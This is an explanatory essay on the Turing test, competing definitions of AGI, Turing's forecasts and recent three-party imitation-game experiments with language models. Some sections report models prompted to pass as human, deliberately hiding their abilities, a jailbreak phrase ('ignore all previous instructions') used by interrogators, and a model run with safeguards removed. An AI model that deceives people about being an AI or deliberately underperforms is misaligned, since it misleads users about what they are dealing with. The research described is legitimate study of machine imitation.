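# The Turing Test, Cognitive Science and How Close Strong AI Is

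## What would it mean for strong AI to be close?

Strong AI is a machine with the general intellectual ability of a human being. Computers have long outperformed people at particular tasks, first arithmetic and later chess. But a person can also learn a trade, follow a joke, plan a journey and negotiate with a landlord, and strong AI would have to match all of this. Researchers, philosophers and businesspeople have disagreed since the mid-twentieth century about how far off such a machine is. They have mostly judged the distance by a conversational test and by the scientific study of the human mind.

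The conversational test is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if interrogators cannot reliably identify it.

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists. It took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers who had studied only behaviour began to explain it by the information processing that produces it. Its theories describe what human thinking involves, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and one can check which of these a machine has.

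AI researchers have mainly followed two approaches. Symbolic AI uses explicit symbols and rules that people write. A symbolic medical program might chain together hundreds of rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" to reach a diagnosis. Connectionism uses networks of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learn from examples by strengthening some connections and weakening others. What the network learns is stored in the strengths of its connections rather than in rules written by a programmer.

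Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are enormous connectionist networks. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually train them further to be useful. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas regards prediction as a special task, because predicting text well takes not only grammar but also a good deal of knowledge about the world.

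### Two senses of "strong AI"

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to name a view he opposed, that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" with its own understanding. He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. His argument against strong AI is the Chinese room thought experiment. Later writers instead used "strong AI" to mean human-level ability, regardless of whether the machine has a mind.

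A machine could be strong AI in one sense without being so in the other. It might do everything a human can do intellectually and still understand nothing, which would make it strong AI in the later sense but not in Searle's. Or a program might have a real but very dim mind, something like a mouse's, and so be strong AI in Searle's sense while falling far short of human ability.

The word "close" fits well only with the later sense of strong AI, which concerns ability. If Searle was right, running the right program is not enough to give a machine a mind, so better programs bring strong AI in his sense no nearer. If he was wrong, it is hard to say which observation would show it. Ability is easier to observe and comes in degrees, so we can at least ask how much of it a machine has.

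### The shifting meaning of AGI

Roughly this kind of human-level machine is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do practically any job that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, and the researcher Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book defines AGI without reference to human ability, as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones their makers had not foreseen. Goertzel still holds this view, telling Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point."

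Then companies began to build toward AGI, and each needed a working definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes the question about work rather than the mind. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This is a different standard, since a system might do most paid work competently without being smarter than the people it replaced.

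For some years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main investor, provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI existed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces changes to this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to earn its early investors the maximum return due to them, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause was dead.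 By September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

Other laboratories set different thresholds. In Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, as summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The company's newer proposal, by Burnell and colleagues, compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, requires "powerful AI" to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating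 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes further and requires a system to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans do.

Much of this spread comes from mixing two dimensions, how many things a system can do and how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Musser describes the first large language models as the reverse, general but barely articulate. Strong AI, in the sense of human-level general ability, would do the whole range of things humans can do, about as well as a capable adult. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that outclasses Nobel laureates is talking about something further off.

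### Level, gap and rate

Even with the definition fixed, asking how close strong AI is combines three questions: what machines can do now, how much is still missing, and how fast that gap is closing. Estimating a date requires answering all three, because a small gap that is closing slowly may take longer to close than a large one that is closing fast.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten components taken from a leading theory of human mental abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each component is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

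Projecting the total score forward is misleading because its components improved at different rates. The total rose 30 points in about two years, to 57 in 2025. At that rate, it would gain the remaining 43 points in a little under three years, putting AGI around 2028. But three of the ten components did not improve at all between the two models: speed, retrieval of stored knowledge, and long-term storage of new memories (on which both models scored zero). Those three account for 23 of the 43 missing points. The components for mathematics and for reading and writing, which supplied a third of the gain, had reached full marks and could add no more. If each component had continued at its own pace, the total would have stalled well short of 100.

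This gives pessimists only limited support, because GPT-4 also scored zero on reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10. Anyone who concluded from the 2023 figures that machines were making no headway on reasoning would have been wrong within two years. A score of zero may mean that progress on a component is stuck, or only that nobody has solved it yet, and the score can't distinguish the two. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5, so these figures no longer show the current level, but it is still difficult to predict dates from scores.

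Most bad arguments about the date leave out one of the three quantities: the current level, the remaining gap or the rate of progress. "It can already do graduate mathematics, so it is nearly here" gives a level but leaves out what else is missing. "It still cannot remember what I told it last week, so it is decades off" gives part of the gap but leaves out the rate. Appeals to exponential growth include a rate but no gap, and a curve can rise steeply for a long time without anyone knowing where on it human ability lies. The gap is usually the hardest of the three to estimate, because it requires a full list of what human intelligence consists of. Burnell and colleagues concede that it remains unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive capabilities.

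### When an observation counts as evidence

Every few months a machine does something new, and people take it, sometimes rightly, as a sign that strong AI is near. An observation is evidence that strong AI is near if it is more probable when strong AI is near than when it is far, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable it is. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new information.

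Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% probability that strong AI is near, meaning within ten years. Out of 100 possible worlds, strong AI would then be near in 20 and far in 80. Suppose also that a machine has a 0.9 probability of passing a test if strong AI is near and 0.6 if it is far. It would pass in 18 of the 20 near worlds and 48 of the 80 far ones. If the machine does pass, only those 66 worlds remain possible, and strong AI is near in 18 of them. So even a pass that made headlines should raise the person's probability by only about seven percentage points, from 20% to about 27%.

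If the probability of a pass is still 0.9 when strong AI is near but only 0.1 when it is far, the machine passes in 18 near worlds and 8 far ones, and the probability that strong AI is near rises to 18 out of 26, about 69%. The increase comes entirely from lowering the probability that a machine passes while strong AI is still far away, which people tend to forget to estimate. That probability is high for a test that a machine can pass with a special-purpose trick, however hard the test is for humans.

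The same rule applies to failures. In the first example the machine fails in 2 near worlds and 32 far ones, so a failure cuts the probability from 20% to about 6%. Passing the easier test is therefore weak evidence that strong AI is near, while failing it is fairly strong evidence that strong AI is far off. But a failure is strong evidence only because it would be so surprising if strong AI were near. A sceptic who points to an absurd blunder has to show that systems on the verge of strong AI would seldom make it, and for many blunders nobody knows how often they would.

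One also cannot simply add up a long list of passes. Passing a second, independent test as well, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, would bring the estimate to 36%, but if the same trick gets a machine through both tests, the second pass barely changes the estimate.

The rule also helps explain the old complaint about moving goalposts. Musser notes that the field redrew the boundary between machine and human after machines mastered chess, again after Go, and again after conversation. This can be an honest correction. When a program that can only play chess beats the world champion, people learn that chess was easier to pass "from far away" than they had supposed. It is less honest when someone who would have called a failure decisive decides, after a pass, that the test never mattered. The best protection against this is to write down both probabilities before the result is in.

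### Why people disagree

People who say that AGI is already here and people who say it is decades away often rely on much the same facts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one version of the first claim, that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on a ladder of levels, a profile of human mental abilities, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that machines were actually replacing workers. The exact tally deserves little weight because one author chose and scored all the definitions. It is harder to dismiss the observation that these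 definitions measure different quantities, so a better measurement of one does not settle the value of another.

Psychologists have debated for more than a century whether a single general factor, which they call *g*, lies behind people's scores on different mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) draws a parallel with AI researchers' dispute about general intelligence, and finds that they have largely conducted it without referring to the psychologists' debate.

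Some of the disagreement is about what should be called "intelligence", not about how language models are made. Agüera y Arcas considers a model trained on a vast body of text general because one can ask it nearly anything. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks that needing so much text counts against the model. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a human and would learn and reason better.

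Even if people agreed on a definition, they would still have a lot to argue about, because they start with different beliefs. In the more informative of the two tests above, with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a pass brings someone who began at 2% to about 16%, and someone who began at 50% to 90%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, though each may well think the other has failed to understand it.

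A declaration of AGI can also move share prices or set off regulation, and it profits the companies best placed to make it. Aguilera Briones adds that a criterion is not false because its author gains by it, but that it makes a poor public standard until someone independent has checked it. No independently checked standard exists yet. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, named a definition or a test when they spoke in September 2026 as if AGI had arrived. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said his company had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

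## What did Turing propose in 1950, and what did he predict?

In the late 1940s British newspapers began to call the first electronic computers "brains". Turing, who worked with one of these machines at Manchester University, thought philosophers should take the idea of machine thought seriously. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He saw no good way to answer it as it stood. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the word "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. So he replaced the question with one about a game.

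### The imitation game

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the first version of the game, which involves no machine. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out from their answers which one is the woman. The answers are typed so that the players' voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator and probably does best by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

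Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The man's success rate is therefore the standard for the machine. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 30 games out of 100, a machine that fools them in 30 out of 100 has done as well as the man.

Some readers have concluded that the machine must pretend to be a woman. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely, because Turing gives the woman's part to a man later in the paper and, in a 1952 broadcast, described the machine as pretending to be a man. Most people now understand the test as whether a machine can pass for human. One version, the three-party test, keeps the structure of the original game by having the interrogator question both a human and a machine.

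Turing never fixed the number of games to play, and scholars still disagree about the pass mark. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three candidates: matching the man-woman baseline, doing better than chance, and meeting a forecast in Turing's paper, in which the interrogator is right no more than 70% of the time. The same result can pass by one standard and fail by another. A machine that fools interrogators in 35 games out of 100 meets the forecast but falls short of chance, and it matches the man-woman baseline only if men fool interrogators no more often than that.

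Turing restricted the game to text to separate intellectual from physical abilities, so that a machine would not lose because of its looks. The questions could cover almost anything, and his sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The machine declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. When asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but elsewhere in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

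Turing also had harder questions than small talk in mind. In another sample dialogue, the interrogator asks the machine about a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, and whether "a winter's day" would do as well. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

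### Criterion or definition?

Copeland finds no support in Turing's paper for the common view that he defined intelligence as the ability to pass his test, since Turing speaks only of a "criterion". Copeland also points to an objection that Turing raised against himself. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away with his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and yet be nothing like a man. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does manage to play well.

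Turing thus accepted that a machine might think and still lose the imitation game, so success may be sufficient for thinking but is not necessary. Copeland compares success to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. A definition of thinking has to hold in every imaginable case, so a machine that finds each reply in an impossibly large table could be a counterexample to it. Such a machine does not count against a criterion, which need only work for machines that someone could build.

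There is good evidence that Turing offered no definition of thinking, since he said in the 1952 broadcast, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". It is less clear that he thought passing the test was sufficient for thinking, and Copeland himself writes only that it "arguably" is. In the same broadcast, Turing suggested calling machines that pass "Grade A" machines, so as not to beg the question of whether they think. He added that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but was "near enough for our present purpose". He seems to have cared more about getting people to consider the experiment than about what to call a machine that passed.

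On this reading, a machine that loses the game has not been shown to lack thought, since it may only be bad at pretending.

### What he forecast, and for when

Turing made two forecasts in the 1950 paper. The first was that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about a billion bits of storage to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This implies a win rate of at least 30%, where the win rate is the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time. Copeland notes that some commentators have reversed the forecast, reporting that machines would deceive the interrogator 70% of the time. Machines first reached 30% after 2000.

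Turing's second forecast was that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Either forecast could come true without the other, because people might say that a machine thinks even if it loses the game, or deny it even if it wins. An opinion poll would be a good way to check this second forecast, although Turing considered a poll an absurd way to find out whether machines think.

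Turing returned to the subject in May 1951, in a series of BBC radio talks by computing pioneers. Jones (2004) recounts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that the first speaker, the mathematician Douglas Hartree, told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Ten days later Turing took a different view, saying he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions in a way that made it "extremely difficult" to guess whether a man or the machine was answering.

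In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing described a two-party test, in which the interrogator questions a single witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. A jury with no experts on machines would do the questioning, and the machine would have to fool "a considerable proportion" of them. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," which meant 2052 or later.

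In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Diane Proudfoot cites this reply against what she calls the myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the start of this century. The forecasts of 1950 and 1952 can both be right, because a machine could manage the easier feat described in 1950 decades before the harder one discussed in 1952. The 1950 forecast concerns five-minute conversations and a 30% win rate for the machine, which leaves the interrogator right more than twice as often as wrong. In 1952 Turing set no time limit, and Copeland thinks he meant full success, with the machine fooling jurors as often as men fool them in the man-woman game.

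The transcript does not state that pass mark explicitly, however, and the 1951 forecast is harder to reconcile with the reply to Newman. In 1951 Turing forecast that by 2000 a machine would be extremely difficult to tell from a man, but eight months later he put what sounds much like the same machine at least a century away. Perhaps he had grown more cautious, or perhaps he had a shorter conversation in mind in 1951. The reply was probably not a slip of the tongue, since Proudfoot reports that the speakers were reading from prepared scripts.

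Turing was too optimistic in predicting a 30% win rate by 2000, but his forecast for the harder standard will prove too pessimistic if a machine meets it before 2052.

### Storage, speed and sixty programmers

Turing based his first forecast on engineering calculations. Digital computers are universal machines, meaning that any one of them can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states, given enough storage and speed and the right program. Turing inferred that playing the game would not require a new kind of machine. The remaining questions were how much storage and speed a computer would need and how to write the program.

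The Manchester computer held about 165,000 bits. Estimates for the human brain ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing favoured the lower end. He believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of this capacity and that visual memories probably took up most of it. He therefore said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". That was still about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine, and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes the figure as "fanciful speculation" for the time. Turing considered storage very important and blamed many of the supposed limits of machines on the small stores of existing ones.

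Turing thought computers probably would not need to be any faster, because the parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

Turing thought the main problem was writing the program. He produced about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits (1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50), just enough to fill the store "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

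The calculation seems to take the fifty years as given and work out how many people would be needed. It shows that the date was not absurd, but gives no independent reason to believe it. Turing himself admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

### The child machine

Writing the program by hand would have taken sixty people fifty years of flawless coding, and Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He reasoned that an adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he proposed programming a child's mind and teaching it. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, people would have to write only the mechanism by hand, and the machine would learn the rest through teaching.

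Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

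Turing suggested teaching the machine with signals of reward and punishment. A reward would make it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely. But he pointed out that if a pupil is taught only this way, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the words of a poem by guessing, is hit for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. He concluded that the teacher also needs a language for giving the machine facts and orders.

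Turing had taught one simple child machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. In the 1952 discussion he added that the machine had learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He hoped for a "snowball effect", in which everything the machine had already learned would make the next thing easier to learn.

The people who make a machine that learns in this way may not understand how it works. From the start of the 1950 paper, Turing wanted the game to be open to a machine that works even though its engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they built it largely by experiment. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In his 1951 talk he compared programming such a machine to planting a seed, since the plant comes up whether or not the gardener understands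 germination.

Large language models resemble Turing's child machine in that their developers write a comparatively short program, rely on training for the rest, and cannot fully explain how the result works. Turing assumed, however, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, while language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

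### How the hardware estimates turned out

Turing's storage figure can be compared with the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that the American company Meta released in 2024, because that size is public. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters, or connection strengths. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes running it with 16 bits per parameter. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure.

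This comparison may be unfair, because Turing was estimating the storage needed to play the game, and a smaller model might play it well enough. But even the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, needs 128 times his figure at the same precision. His 10⁹ bits would hold only about 62 million such parameters. His estimate looks much too low for machines of this type, though someone may find a design that needs less storage.

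Turing was right that engineers would provide the storage he called for by 2000, but he underestimated how much would be needed. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, roughly the working memory of a good home computer that year. The larger Llama model does, however, fall within the range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits that he quoted for the whole brain.

Turing was further off about speed. In a 1947 lecture, he said the ACE, a computer he was then designing, would take a little over two milliseconds to multiply two numbers. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly 405 billion multiplications for each word, or piece of a word, it produces. At the ACE's speed, producing each word or piece would take more than 25 years.

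By 1952 Turing took speed more seriously. When Newman objected that some programs would need thousands of millions of years to finish, Turing agreed that time was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty". It reassured him that brains think in a reasonable time. Newman thought it very unlikely that engineers could ever make computers more than one or two thousand times faster, but they have since made them many millions of times faster.

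Turing's programming estimate holds up best as an argument for the child machine. At his rate of a thousand digits a day, writing the 6.5 × 10¹² bits of the larger Llama model would take about 355,000 people fifty years. Meta set those bits by training the model instead of having engineers write them by hand.

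## Have machines passed the Turing test?

Machines, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, have passed the Turing test in the form researchers usually run, a conversation of a few minutes with an interrogator without special training. Whether any machine could get through hours of expert questioning is still open.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each message for keywords and built its reply from a template, so "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" PARRY, a program from 1972, played a paranoid patient. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) recounts that physicians who read transcripts found it difficult to tell PARRY from a human. Both roles made the programmer's job easier, because a therapist can answer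 a question with another question and a paranoid patient can change the subject without seeming out of character.

From 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner paid for a yearly Turing test contest. Early rules limited the judges to a single topic chosen by the witness. The most humanlike program won a bronze medal each year, and later rules added a $25,000 silver medal for convincing half the judges. No program won the silver medal. The contests stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out, as Biever (2023) reported in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail*.

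In 2014 the University of Reading held a contest and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Its makers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and it convinced about a third of the judges. The organisers counted this as a pass because Turing had forecast that judges would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time. Copeland objected that they had mistaken a forecast for a pass mark. He also thought the judges might have made allowances for the boy's limited conversation.

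Large language models did better, at first in two-party tests. In a 2024 test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues note that the same interrogators took real humans for humans 67% of the time, so GPT-4 still fell short of the people it was imitating. Interrogators who meet one witness at a time may also be trusting or suspicious towards all of them, which shifts every score. In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that exactly one of two witnesses is a machine and can compare them directly.

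### The San Diego experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released as a preprint in 2025, reports the most thorough three-party experiments so far. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and, separately, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes to decide which witness was human. The two groups played 1,023 games. A typical conversation with one witness had eight messages, or about four questions and four answers.

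The machines were GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B, the older GPT-4o and a version of ELIZA. Every language model received a basic prompt with the rules of the game, some recent news, and the instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt describing a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

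| Machine | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both groups | Interrogators right, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

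Before collecting the data, Jones and Bergen registered the hypothesis that interrogators would do no better than chance against the models with a persona. But a win rate of 50% is hard to interpret, because bored interrogators who picked at random would also produce it, and then any machine would pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they were paying enough attention to spot a weak imitation.

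Llama's result is less secure than that of GPT-4.5, whose win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. Llama won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because the figure is not significantly below half. But with so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, and at the low end the students would be identifying the human nearly two times in three.

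Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can beat real people at seeming human because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what humans and machines are like, and a machine can fit that idea better than an actual stranger does. But if interrogators pick the machine as the human 73% of the time, the two witnesses are not indistinguishable, since anyone who reversed every verdict would be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in this way too, and that one of two human witnesses might also win most of the games between them. That seems a fair defence of the pass. The 73% result also suggests that interrogators who learned how they had been going wrong might improve quickly, and Jones and Bergen propose testing whether practice with feedback helps.

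They then repeated the experiment with 205 more people from Prolific and 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant, but interrogators again did no better than chance against either language model.

### Small talk and typos

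Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves. In the five-minute games, most interrogators made small talk. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with, so it isn't clear that the tricks themselves caused their success. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because the models had learned from a lot of writing about being in love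 or feeling the wind.

Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase (27%), or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some said they could just tell. A witness's lack of knowledge was among the more reliable reasons. A language model that answers an obscure question correctly reveals that it is a machine, so a good imitator has to hide much of what it can do, as Turing expected a machine to do when given a hard sum. Some people judged ELIZA human for a similar reason, because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They could hardly have formed that impression before polite chatbots became common.

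### Scoring Turing's forecast

The last column of the table shows interrogator accuracy, which is 100% minus the win rate. Turing forecast that it would be at most 70%. GPT-4.5 and Llama meet this forecast easily with a persona. Without one, they still meet it, with interrogator accuracy of 64% and 62%, but GPT-4o does not, at 79%.

When the models had no persona, the results depended on who the interrogators were. Psychology undergraduates picked the human 72% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 74% against Llama. Both figures are just over Turing's limit, but with only 50 to 65 games each, the true rates could easily be below it. The Prolific group, whose average age was 39, is probably closer to Turing's "average interrogator" than the students are, and it was right only 58% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 53% against Llama.

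The Prolific group was also right only 73% of the time against ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches keywords. ELIZA thus came within three percentage points of Turing's target. Either the target was easier to meet than it sounds, or five minutes of small talk is too easy a test. Turing's forecast came true later than he predicted, in 2014 if Eugene Goostman counts and otherwise about 25 years late.

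Turing's original standard was the man's success rate in the man-woman game. Temtsin and colleagues staged this game with 37 groups of three people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators were right in 16 games, or 43%, so the men won 57%. Llama (56%), GPT-5 (59%) and GPT-4.5 (73%) all did about as well or better. The comparison is rough, because the players came from another country and had no time limit. But the men's result was not distinguishable from chance, so Turing's standard and the 50% standard may be nearly the same in practice.

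### Why GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo in the man's place. They set no time limit, and interrogators took about 14 minutes on average. All but one of the interrogators identified the machine. If they had been guessing, the chance of so many correct answers would have been less than one in a billion.

The researchers see this as evidence that earlier claims of a pass came from loose versions of the test, and they particularly criticize the five-minute limit. But machines also passed in Jones and Bergen's longer games, which lasted 15 minutes, about as long as the average game in New Zealand. Something other than time must explain most of the difference in results.

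GPT-4-Turbo may have done badly because it is older than GPT-4.5. The closely related GPT-4o also did badly in San Diego. The prompt may also have been a cause. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the university, write in formal language, answer in no more than two sentences and make frequent grammatical errors. Formal prose full of mistakes is an odd way for a student to chat. They also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself, so its speed could have exposed it unless the software added a delay, as Jones and Bergen's did.

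Restrepo Echavarría, in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025), also concluded from a small three-party test that the model failed. The philosopher Marco Giunti replied that the criteria were too rigid and the data too limited to justify this conclusion. He distinguishes the pass mark, which is a probability, from the games researchers use to estimate it. His objection has little force against 36 correct verdicts out of 37, but it applies just as much to small studies in which the machine does well.

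A machine can also lose the game by refusing to answer a question. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared people and machines on six tasks, including conversation. Their 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes a live three-party game in which interrogators caught GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, partly because it might respond to questions about politics or violence by saying that it was an AI and could not answer. When the researchers switched to a Llama model with its safeguards turned off, interrogators were no longer always right. Training a model to be honest about what it is will make it worse at the imitation game, whatever else it can do.

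### Who writes the persona

The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen answer the possible objection that the prompt's writers deserve the credit. They argue that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They still think the gap in win rates matters. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes.

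A newer model seems to have managed the second part as well. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test of ChatGPT 5.2, run in Finnish in May 2026. The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed playing a Finn aged between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, is sometimes evasive, and does not try to seem clever or helpful. They used this prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

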